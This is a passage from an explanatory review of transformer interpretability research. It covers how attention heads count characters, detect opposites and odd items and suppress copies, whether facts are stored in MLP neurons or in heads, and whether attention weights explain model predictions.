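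Gurnee and colleagues then tried 180 two-character sequences. Most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately from its original 0.79, and a newline usually remained the top prediction. The few that disrupted the prediction badly were mostly code symbols such as ">>" and "||". Sequences that drew more attention away from its usual targets tended to affect the prediction more. This is a correlation, but the researchers had already used the mechanism to find the "@@" example, which makes coincidence less likely.

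### Attempts to reproduce the finding

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers have looked for the same mechanism in open ones. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), researchers at the technology company T-Tech studied several model families on text wrapped at 150 characters. For each layer, they fitted a probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity, here the character count, from the vector at a position.

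| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best R² for the count | Layer with the best R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |

GPT-2 mostly fails at the task. Even its largest version predicted only 19.7% of the newlines correctly, so size is not the main reason. T-Tech suspects the training data. The stronger models do have a count that lies on a smooth curve, but it is never clearest in the first two layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found it in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

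The count is about equally readable in the two Pythia models, yet the smaller one predicts far fewer newlines. A model may have a usable count and still be bad at comparing it with the line width. T-Tech did not examine the boundary heads, which would make this comparison, so its results support only the existence of the count.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) added interventions on Llama-3.1-8B. The model's first predicted newline was an average of 13.5 characters from the correct width. The count again formed a helix, mostly in three dimensions of layer 5. Removing those dimensions increased the error sharply, while removing three random ones had little effect.

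Todd and colleagues then trained the model to make its helix more regular, without training it on where the line should break. The error fell to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But when they copied only the more regular helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. The helix is therefore necessary for good line-breaking in this model, but its irregularity explains little of the original error. The training must also have improved something outside the helix's dimensions.

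The best evidence for boundary heads in another model comes from a different task. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word. They swapped vectors between prompts and found that the model last uses the stored length in layer 18. Only three heads in that layer wrote a noticeable amount from the position where the length was stored. One head's output was largest fairly early in the sentence, another's grew around the middle, and the third's peaked at the end.

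The same heads also work when the prompt doesn't state a length. After two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third will be as long. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the vectors at the ends of the first two strings with vectors from a prompt with shorter strings, and the model then ended the third string at roughly the shorter length. In two of the three heads, the query for a position matched best with the key for about the same length, as in the line-breaking study. The third head tended to match early positions with longer lengths.

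This reproduces the comparison in an open model and on new tasks, but two of the three researchers had worked on the original study. The researchers also identified the heads by the size of their outputs and did not disable them to see what would happen.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) had less success when they looked for similar geometry in other ordered quantities. They studied the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of code, positions in tables and the size of numbers in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. For each head, they measured how much its query matrix rearranged the distances between the average vectors for different values. A score of 0 means the pattern of distances stayed the same.

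For indentation, Qwen3-4B had the highest score, 0.80, and the heads that rearranged the values most kept them in order. The Gemma models scored only 0.21 and 0.33. For the size of numbers, Qwen3-4B also scored high, at 0.72, but the order was lost, and no model had a clear curve. Bracket depth was already in order before any head had run, so the heads had nothing to construct. Bassi and Tomar tested what probes could read, not what the models predicted. Their results therefore don't rule out other ways of using these quantities, but they suggest that models don't treat every ordered quantity the way Claude 3.5 Haiku treats characters in a line.

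### Turning "small" into "large"

Some heads change the meaning of what they read. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the French for "The opposite of 'small' is", and it answered "grand" ("big"), an idea that doesn't appear in the prompt. They traced the step from "small" to "large" to a limited set of heads, using their method for explaining attention scores by features.

These heads seem to detect when the prompt calls for an opposite. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the features for "opposite" in the heads' queries, the model began to answer with "peu" and "faible", which are closer to synonyms of "small". Weakening the features for adjectives in the keys had a similar but smaller effect. The evidence comes from one prompt, so it does not show how many pairs of opposites the heads can handle.

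In the same model, Kamath and colleagues found heads that check whether two things fit together. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. Changing "yellow" to "red" only in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that the model first worked out the right colour or sum and then compared it with the one given.

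### Finding the item that does not belong

Luger and colleagues examined a head in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku that often attends between places and people. Its attention pattern made little sense at first. From "Madrid" it attended to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić had played for Real Madrid. From "Europe" it attended to Zambia, the only non-European country in a list.

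One test of whether the head picks out the item that does not belong used 185 generated sentences, each stating that five cities were in one country when one of them was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. Choosing at random would pick the foreign city 20% of the time.

The head's matrices reverse the natural association between a country and its cities, so a country's own cities get low scores. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities have an average similarity of +0.17. After the head turns the country into a query and the cities into keys, that average falls to −0.47, while the average for cities in other countries is +0.01.

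The softmax then converts these low scores into attention weights. If the scores are the similarities multiplied by ten, and the softmax covers only the five cities, the foreign city gets about 97% of the attention. A city is foreign only relative to a country, so the head's selection depends on a relation between the cities and the country.

The head behaved similarly in the text about a trip to Zambia. It attended with a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a", where an earlier head had written features related to Zambia. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, compared with a median of 0.27 for the other 51 African countries. They caution that this is only part of what the head does. Some texts it responds to strongly are not about places, and others contain no item that stands out.

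### Suppressing a copy

In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found negative heads that attend to a name and lower its score. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explained in *Copy Suppression* (2023) what one of these heads, head 7 in layer 10, does across ordinary text. When earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already occurred, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and makes the word less likely. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love". The head attends to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

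McDougall and colleagues checked both halves of this in the head's weights, assuming for simplicity that each vector represents only one token. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attended to the token, that token's own score was among the ten it lowered most. For 95.7%, a query representing a prediction of the token matched the token's own key better than any other token's key.

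They then ran the model on ordinary web text with a restricted version of the head. It could use only the earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting, and could only lower those tokens' own scores. The restricted head kept 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's predictions. That makes this account of a head unusually complete, though it does not predict exactly when or how strongly the head acts.

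Copy suppression also helps explain why later heads partly make up for the loss when researchers disable the name-mover heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. About 39% of this compensation comes from two negative heads, which no longer have a copied name to suppress. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, a later reproducibility study, found general copy suppression in heads that favour learned facts over contradictory statements in the prompt.

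### If a head is linear, where is the calculation?

A good objection to calling any of this calculation by heads is that a head is linear when its attention weights are held fixed, as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment. With fixed weights, it can't apply a threshold or multiply two of its inputs. The calculation must then lie in how the head sets its attention weights, in adding the outputs of several heads, or in the neurons that take the result as input.

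In most of these cases, the calculation happens in the choice of attention weights. If one fixed a boundary head's attention weights at their values for a line with eight characters left, its output would no longer depend on the present character count. The comparison takes place entirely in the QK circuit and the softmax, and so does the choice of the foreign city. Both are parts of the head, so fixing the attention weights removes the step in question and cannot show that the head does no calculation. A ReLU neuron is also linear if one fixes whether it is on or off, but nobody concludes from this that neurons don't calculate.

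The heads for opposites are an exception to the idea that heads only copy, because their OV circuit could turn "small" into "large" even with fixed weights. This is a modest kind of calculation, since the head applies an association learned in training to whatever it reads. A linear map can also lower a score instead of raising it, as in copy suppression. The harder part of copy suppression is matching the model's current prediction with an earlier word.

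Adding heads together can't supply the missing nonlinearity, because a sum of linear maps is still linear. In the example of the two imaginary heads, the path turns a corner because their attention weights change at different points in the line. Addition is still needed, because a single head can't produce the detailed curve that the comparison requires. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a head's output is a weighted combination of its inputs, so the curvature of those inputs limits how curved the output can be. It may be more accurate to say that a group of heads counts the characters than that any one head does.

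Neurons account for some of the rest. A feature that responds only when the next word is too long needs a threshold, which neurons can provide. Neurons also produce some of the information that heads use. McDougall and colleagues had to start their analysis from token vectors that already included the output of the first layer's neurons, and the odd-one-out head is deep enough in the model that neurons could have supplied the link between a city and its country.

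The counting heads in the first layer are the hardest case for this reply, because they run before any neurons. Gurnee and colleagues could estimate the count from the heads' summed output with an R² of 0.93. They made each estimate by choosing the best match among 150 possible counts, which is not a linear step, so the heads had not reduced the count to a single number. But no token's starting vector contained information about the line's length, and only heads had acted on those vectors.

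So heads can compare positions, or combine many of them, and write a result that is not in the text. None of these studies shows heads carrying out a whole task, such as line-breaking, without neurons. Researchers chose these heads because they looked interesting, and it is still unknown how common such heads are compared with those that mainly copy.

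## Do heads handle the text at hand while neurons hold learned facts?

A language model needs a fact it learned in training to continue "The Space Needle is in the city of", because the answer is not in the prompt. It needs the name from the prompt to continue "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor". A common view is that neurons supply the learned fact and heads supply the word from the prompt. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, attributes the learning of factual connections primarily to MLP layers.

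The architecture makes this division plausible. Only heads can read information from other positions, and neurons have about two thirds of each layer's weights, which gives them more room for facts. But heads also have learned weights, and some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku seem to use them to get from "small" to its opposite, "large". Neurons can also work on the prompt, because they receive the information that heads bring to their position.

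### What activates a neuron

Geva and colleagues described an MLP layer as a lookup table, then examined what its entries contain. They picked ten neurons from each of the 16 layers of a model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that activated it most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

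The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns mostly concerned wording, such as one neuron whose examples all ended in "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16 they more often concerned meaning, such as television shows or a range of times.

Geva and colleagues also converted each neuron's output vector into scores for the tokens in the vocabulary. They compared the highest-scoring token with the token that followed the neuron's strongest example in the training text. In the first ten layers, the two almost never matched. In later layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing.

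Some neurons link a kind of text to a likely next word, but even in the upper layers most neurons failed this strict test. The patterns are also rarely facts like the location of the Space Needle. A neuron that responds to text about television shows often depends on heads to bring information about the topic to its position, so it applies a learned association to information from the prompt.

### Locating and rewriting a fact

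Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model recalls a particular fact. In their method, causal tracing, they first run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its activations. They then run it again with random noise added to the token vectors of "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model stop predicting "Seattle". Finally, they keep the noise but restore some of the recorded activations. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those activations carried information about the answer.

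They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring the output of MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject, and that heads in later layers copy this information to where the model makes its prediction.

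To test this, they tried to rewrite facts by changing one MLP layer. Let k be the list of all the layer's neuron activations and W the matrix of the neurons' output vectors, so that the layer writes Wk. They record the activations k* at the end of the subject's name and search for an output v* that would make the model give a new answer, such as "Paris". They then change W so that it turns k* into v*. Leaving out a correction for neurons that tend to be active together, the change is

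W_new = W + (v* − W k*) k*ᵀ / (k* · k*)

For any other pattern of activations k, the layer's output changes by

(v* − W k*) × (k* · k) / (k* · k*)

The edit changes the output by nearly the full amount for a pattern close to k*, and not at all for a pattern at right angles to it. It should therefore carry over to other sentences about the Space Needle without affecting most other subjects.

The edits by Meng and colleagues largely worked. In GPT-2 XL, the new, false answer was more probable than the true one for 22.2% of the facts before editing and 100% afterwards. When the prompts were reworded, it was more probable in 96.4% of cases after editing. For similar subjects that the edits were not meant to change, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, the model wrote about Curie working with a fellow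 physician.

This method treats a fact as a link between a pattern of activations across the whole layer and an output. An older idea is that a fact belongs to a few "knowledge neurons", which researchers can identify and change individually. When Meng and colleagues tried a method based on that idea on GPT-2 XL, the false answer became more likely than the true one in only 28.7% of cases, barely more than without any edit. Its developers had demonstrated it on BERT, a different kind of transformer, so it may have been at a disadvantage. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that GPT-2 XL has a few neurons dedicated to each fact.

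### Why a successful edit does not show where the fact was

If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best in the layer that stores the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They used causal tracing to estimate how much each layer contributed to recalling each fact, then edited the fact at different layers.

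The tracing result for a fact was almost unrelated to how well editing that fact worked. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits in GPT-J, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to change, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

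The average edit achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points of the remaining 41.5%.

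Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information about a subject over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, Meng and colleagues' edits show that an MLP layer can hold a fact, but not that the edited layer held the original one. The tracing results don't depend on editing and still point to MLP layers. Hase and colleagues edited only MLP layers, so their experiment doesn't compare neurons with heads.

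Experiments that add knowledge to a model also give only indirect evidence about where it stores the knowledge it already has. In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026), training only the MLP layers on geometry theorems gave slightly better results on questions that combine text and images than training all layers did. This suggests that MLP layers are a good place to put new knowledge.

### How heads take part in recalling a fact

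In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how information moves from the subject's name to the prediction when a model recalls a fact. One of their prompts was "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". They tested GPT-J and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, using only prompts that the models answered correctly.

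In the early layers, the vector at the last token of the subject's name gains information about the subject. For "Iron Man", the tokens that best matched this vector included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 best-matching tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Removing the output of early MLP layers at that position reduced this share by about 88% in GPT-2, while removing the output of attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

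The last position in the prompt then receives information about the relation, "is owned by", and later information about the subject. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%.

At this point, the heads do more than copy the subject's vector. In GPT-2, for 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention layer's output favoured the model's final answer over every other token. The same was true of MLP layers for 31.3% of prompts. In the subject's vector, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average. The heads had therefore picked out Beats Music's owner from the other information in its vector.

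In a more precise version of the common view, neurons supply many facts about a subject and heads select the one needed to complete the prompt. In this version, heads help recall learned facts, even if neurons store them.

### Training a transformer with one part frozen

Studies of finished models can't easily show what each part is able to learn. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, instead trained small transformers in which some weights stayed at the random values they had before training. They compared four versions of the Llama design:

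- In the standard model, all weights are trainable.
- In the frozen-MLP model, the neurons' weights stay random.
- In the frozen-QK model, the matrices for queries and keys stay random, but the rest of each head is trainable.
- In the fixed-mixing model, which they call MixiT, each head mixes positions in random proportions that never change, whatever the text contains.

To test how the models use a prompt, the researchers gave them up to 30 random pairs of tokens followed by the first token of one pair, and the models had to produce its partner. A harder version chains several of these lookups. In "adcada", the final "a" leads back to the previous "a", which is followed by "d". That "d" leads back to an earlier "d", which is followed by "c", so the answer after two steps is "c".

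To test learned knowledge, researchers trained the models on 262,144 random pairs, where each answer was one of 512 numbers. Because the pairs were random, a model could only memorise them.

| | Standard | Frozen MLP | Frozen QK | Fixed mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from the prompt (%) | 100 | 100 | 97.01 | 11.24 |
| Chained retrieval (%) | 99.99 | 99.89 | 96.73 | 48.58 |
| Random pairs memorised (%) | 100 | 19 | 69 | 67 |
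| Trainable weights in the memorisation test | 790,400 | 394,880 | 724,352 | 724,736 |
| Bits memorised per trainable weight | 2.98 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.18 |
| Loss on Wikipedia articles | 2.78 | not given | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Loss on educational web pages | 3.05 | not given | 3.16 | 4.08 |

Together, the retrieval and memorisation results are the best direct evidence for the common view. A model with random neurons could still retrieve from the prompt perfectly but memorised little, while one with fixed mixing memorised two thirds of the pairs but could hardly retrieve.

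However, freezing the neurons also removed half of the trainable weights, so the model would probably have memorised less whatever those weights did. The bits per weight partly correct for this. Each answer is worth 9 bits, because 2⁹ is 512, so the figure is

262,144 × 9 × accuracy ÷ trainable weights

By this measure, the frozen-MLP model still did only half as well as the frozen-QK model. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two models' figures, but the figures in the table agree with the formula.) The standard model's 2.98 is a minimum, because that model memorised every pair and might have been able to memorise more.

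The heads also contributed. Freezing the queries and keys took only 66,048 weights out of training, about 8% of the total, but lowered memorisation by 31 percentage points. Freezing the MLP layers took out 395,520 weights and lowered memorisation by 81 points. Memorisation therefore fell more than twice as much per frozen weight for the queries and keys. Dong and colleagues conclude that neurons do most of the memorising but that they work together with trained attention.

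The frozen-MLP model also memorised about 50,000 pairs, or 19%, while guessing would get 0.2% right. Its neurons could not learn, so it must have stored them in its heads and token vectors.

### What frozen queries and keys show

The frozen-QK model succeeds at retrieval even though its W_QK matrices stay random, but training can still affect where its heads look. The score between two positions depends on the text, because W_QK compares the vectors at those positions, and training can change those vectors. In the "Gigamuru" example, the induction head has to match "Doctor" at the last position with the information "the previous token was Doctor" at position 2. A random W_QK matches "Doctor" with some arbitrary direction, and the trained part of an earlier head can learn to write the information in that direction so that the two match. Dong and colleagues found a previous-token head and an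 induction head in a trained frozen-QK model.

Their experiment therefore shows that induction heads can form without any training of the query and key matrices. It doesn't show that a model can do without attention that depends on the text, since the fixed-mixing model failed at retrieval. Training these matrices still helped, since the frozen-QK model's accuracy fell sooner than the standard model's as the number of pairs in the prompt grew.

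Freezing the queries and keys also made predictions on ordinary text noticeably worse. Perplexity rose from about 16 to 22 on Wikipedia articles and from about 21 to 24 on web pages, assuming the reported log perplexities use natural logarithms. Dong and colleagues call these results competitive, which is fair for the web pages but generous for Wikipedia.

Dong and colleagues also prove that, for inputs within a bounded range, a single layer with frozen queries and keys can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the current and earlier positions. The theorem doesn't specify how many heads this requires. They don't report the frozen-MLP model's loss on ordinary text. This is the most useful missing result, because it would have shown how much trained neurons matter outside artificial tasks.

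### Facts in the weights of heads

A matrix can store facts without any neurons, much as the single matrix in linear attention stores keys and values. Each subject's vector serves as a key, and its answer's vector serves as the value. If the vectors point in random directions, the right answer usually stands out from the interference. A head's OV circuit could be such a matrix, fixed in training, and turn "Beats" into "Apple" directly.

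Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, worked out how many pairs an associative memory can store. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number grows with d × m, both for a matrix of rank m that acts on vectors with d entries and for an MLP layer with m neurons. Heads and neurons can therefore store a similar number of facts per weight.

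They also considered a one-layer transformer that has to find a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", among irrelevant tokens and give the right answer. They proved that it can answer every question correctly if either its heads or its neurons have enough weights for all the facts. A model could therefore store more facts in its heads and fewer in its neurons, or the reverse.

The proofs do give neurons one advantage. The proof for heads alone assumes that vectors have at least roughly as many entries as a relation has possible answers. GPT-2 small's vectors have 768 entries, but a person could have been born in many thousands of places. The proof that includes neurons doesn't need this assumption. However, Nichani and colleagues don't show that heads fail without it. Their theorems also concern what a transformer can store, which may differ from what training produces.

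There is some evidence that trained models store facts in heads. Geva and colleagues (2023) multiplied heads' OV matrices by token vectors to see which outputs each token would lead to. They looked at cases where an attention layer's output favoured the correct answer. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head had the answer among its ten strongest outputs for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2, these associations were spread across 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the model, and some heads held hundreds of them.

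This is only an approximation, because a head in an upper layer receives vectors that earlier layers have changed a great deal. It also doesn't show that the model needed the association in the head, since the subject's vector may already have contained the answer.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *visualizing small attention only transformers*, examined a model that had no neurons but had learned which token follows each pair of tokens. The post reports no clear division of the pairs among the heads. If larger models store facts in heads in the same way, listing each head's associations separately would miss many of those facts.

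The balance may also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that blocking early MLP layers greatly reduced factual recall in GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models based on Qwen, blocking early attention layers also reduced it substantially. The paper concludes that these models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

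That conclusion is less certain than the result. Names often consist of several tokens, which early heads have to combine before any part of the model can recognise the subject. Blocking those heads would harm recall even if they stored nothing. In another test in the same paper, disconnecting selected attention layers of Qwen-2.5-1.5B reduced the measured effect by 8%, while disconnecting selected MLP layers reduced it by 84%. According to the paper, the blocking test is more reliable, but the two tests disagree, so the answer depends heavily on the method.

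*Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that bypass the attention in chosen layers and leave the MLP layers running, and concludes that attention in the deeper layers is primarily responsible for memorisation. This conclusion has a similar problem, because the heads in those layers could be storing what the model memorised or reading it from where neurons had written it.

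### Neurons that work on the prompt

Naganna and colleagues found a small set of neurons in three Llama 3 models that do arithmetic on numbers that first appear in the prompt, which suggests that neurons do more than hold learned facts. The models used largely the same neurons whether the problem was written in symbols, words or Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failures for addition and subtraction.

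Every neuron gives a fixed response to its input, so a fixed response alone shouldn't count as holding a fact. The neurons that do arithmetic each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number within a certain range or a result with a certain remainder, and training fixed those responses. A defender of the common view could call this a kind of lookup, but then the view would be true of neurons whatever they did, and it would no longer distinguish recalling that Paris is in France from adding two numbers.

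Other neurons are even harder to describe as holding facts. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues studied GPT-2 models trained from different starting points and found neurons whose activation depends on the token's position in the text. They also found neurons that regulate the model's confidence by making its next-token probabilities more or less spread out, and neurons that can switch off a head.

Heads and neurons also work together on single steps of a prediction. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) started from neurons that promote one particular next token and looked for the heads that activate them. They found that some heads detect contexts in which the token is likely and activate the neuron in response. The prediction needs both, because the neuron determines which token is promoted and the head determines when.

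A model can be built to divide these roles cleanly between heads and neurons. In *MemoryLLM*, the MLP layers are trained separately from attention and take token vectors directly as input, so what they retrieve depends only on the token. In an ordinary transformer, it also depends on the token's context.

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the parts of a model used for recall from those used for reasoning. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 30 questions that required recalling a fact and 30 that required reasoning, many of the latter being puzzles about unfamiliar languages. They found the layers, heads and neurons that were more active for one kind of question and disabled them. Disabling the recall parts lowered accuracy by 15% on recall and 2% on reasoning. Disabling the reasoning parts lowered it by 3% on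 recall and 14% on reasoning.

Both groups contained heads and neurons. Of the heads with a consistent preference, 239 favoured recall and 219 favoured reasoning. If the result holds up, heads and neurons are each split between recall and reasoning. But with 30 questions of each kind, a change of 15% is only four or five answers. The paper also places reasoning mainly in the later layers, but it lists only layers 1, 2 and 18 as consistently favouring reasoning.

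### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies cleanly separates the part that stores a fact from the parts that pass it on. A better test would be to give two copies of a large model different facts and then swap parts between them.

Researchers could stop training a large model partway and make two copies. Both would continue training on the same ordinary text, but with different invented facts mixed in. Copy A might learn that a well-known actor was born in Lisbon, and copy B that the same actor was born in Oslo. The facts would involve names the model already knows, so early heads wouldn't have to learn to assemble new ones. The token vectors would stay fixed so that neither copy could store the facts there.

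The researchers would then combine the heads of copy A with the MLP layers of copy B. If this hybrid answers "Oslo", the fact came with the neurons, and if it answers "Lisbon", it came with the heads. The reverse hybrid should give the other answer. If both hybrids lose the fact but still predict ordinary text well, the copies probably stored it in heads and neurons jointly. With thousands of invented facts, the experiment could measure how often each result occurs and whether the result depends on the kind of fact.

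*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) provides a small precedent for exchanging parts. Researchers constructed MLP layers that store chosen facts, then changed what a transformer recalled by replacing its MLP layer with a new one. Because they built the facts into those layers, this shows that a transformer can use facts stored in neurons, but it doesn't show where ordinary training puts facts. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) found a trade-off between how many facts such a layer stores and how well the surrounding transformer can use them. A hybrid might therefore fail to recall a fact that its neurons still contain, because the other copy's heads can't use it. Making the copies late enough in training for their parts to stay compatible would reduce this risk. But facts learned late may end up in different places from those learned early, so the experiment would need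 copies made at several stages of training.

It would also need a version in which heads and neurons have equal numbers of trainable weights. Otherwise, facts might end up in the neurons only because the neurons have twice as many weights.

Testing the other half of the common view, that heads handle the prompt, requires a larger version of Dong and colleagues' experiment. It should add the missing test of a model with frozen MLPs on ordinary text, and again give each version the same number of trainable weights. Researchers could then measure the loss separately for words that the earlier text determines, such as a repeated surname, and for words that require a learned fact. If the common view is right, freezing the neurons should mainly raise the loss on words that require a learned fact, while keeping the mixing of positions fixed should mainly raise it on words that the earlier text determines.

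## Does where a head looks show what it does?

Much of the case that heads remember words came from pictures of attention weights. A typical picture draws lines from one word to the others, with thicker lines for larger weights. If the thickest line from the second "Doctor" leads to "Smith", the head seems to be recalling the name. In 2019 researchers debated in print whether such pictures explain anything, although they tested an older kind of network than the transformer.

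### The dispute of 2019

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied recurrent networks with one attention layer, on tasks such as deciding whether a movie review is positive. The network reads the review in both directions and produces a vector for each word. Attention then gives each vector a weight, and the network predicts from the weighted average. People often took the words with the largest weights to be the reason for the prediction.

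If attention weights are the reason for a model's prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace measured how much the prediction changes when a word is removed and how sensitive it is to a small change in the word's vector. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On movie reviews, τ was about 0.30 between attention and the removal measure, and 0.37 between attention and the sensitivity measure. On posts about hockey and baseball, it was only about 0.1 for both. The two other measures mostly agreed with each other much better than with attention.

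Different weights should also lead to different predictions. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights among the words. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the network had put a large weight on "waste". Moving that weight to words such as "was" left the prediction the same, and shuffling the weights changed it by a median of 0.006. But when a network had predicted from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the notes were decisive.

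Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the comparison with other measures convincing but objected to the altered weights, which Jain and Wallace had picked separately for each review without asking whether any trained network would produce them. A prediction of this kind is one number and an average review has 179 tokens, so, unsurprisingly, many sets of weights lead to the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention weights provide "an explanation; not *the* explanation".

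In their own tests, networks that gave every word equal weight did almost as well as ordinary ones on two news tasks, so those tasks can't be used to test claims about attention. On the diabetes task, ordinary networks trained from different random starting points already disagreed substantially about the weights for healthy patients, so a deliberately different set of weights is less remarkable there.

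For a fairer version of the search, they trained whole networks to match an original network's predictions while using different attention weights. The networks succeeded, but their weights could not differ as much as when each review had its own set. They then gave several sets of attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. The table shows the simpler network's F1 scores, which measure accuracy, with 1 being perfect.

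| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anemia | Short movie comments | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights evidently contain information about which words matter, and except on the anemia task the alternative weights contain much less of it.

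I think both papers were largely right, but about different claims. A large weight on a word doesn't prove that the network based its prediction on that word, and Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should concern anyone looking for one faithful explanation. But the weights aren't arbitrary, and they can support a plausible explanation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rest mainly on experiments. Those experiments also involve a single layer of attention just before the output, whereas a transformer has many layers of heads.

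Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed with the sensitivity measure much better in a simpler network, where each word's vector depended on that word alone. The agreement there was about 0.65 on movie reviews. They suspected that the recurrent network had lowered the agreement by mixing information between words before attention was applied. Transformers also mix information between words, so this result is relevant to them.

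### A large weight can carry little

A head's output is a sum over positions. Each term is the attention weight on position j times W_OV x_j, the vector that the OV circuit computes from that position. A plot of the attention weights doesn't show how long these vectors are. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a position whose vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 to one whose vector has length 2. Their contributions have lengths 0.08 and 0.4, so the position with the smaller weight contributes five times as much.

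Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured these lengths in BERT, a transformer whose heads can attend to both earlier and later positions. BERT's input includes a separator token at the end of each passage. Clark and colleagues had found that separators and punctuation receive very large weights. But changing the weights on separators hardly affected BERT's predictions, so Clark and colleagues guessed that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to collect.

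The lengths support that guess. For separators, the attention weight and the length of the vector had a correlation of −0.69, so the heads that attended most to a separator tended to take least from it. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. BERT also takes less from common words, almost entirely because their vectors are shorter. The weights were nearly unrelated to how common a word is, so a plot of them would not show this effect.

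The length of a contribution is a better guide to its influence than its attention weight, but a long contribution can still have little effect. Another long contribution can cancel it, or a later part of the model may be insensitive to the direction in which the head writes.

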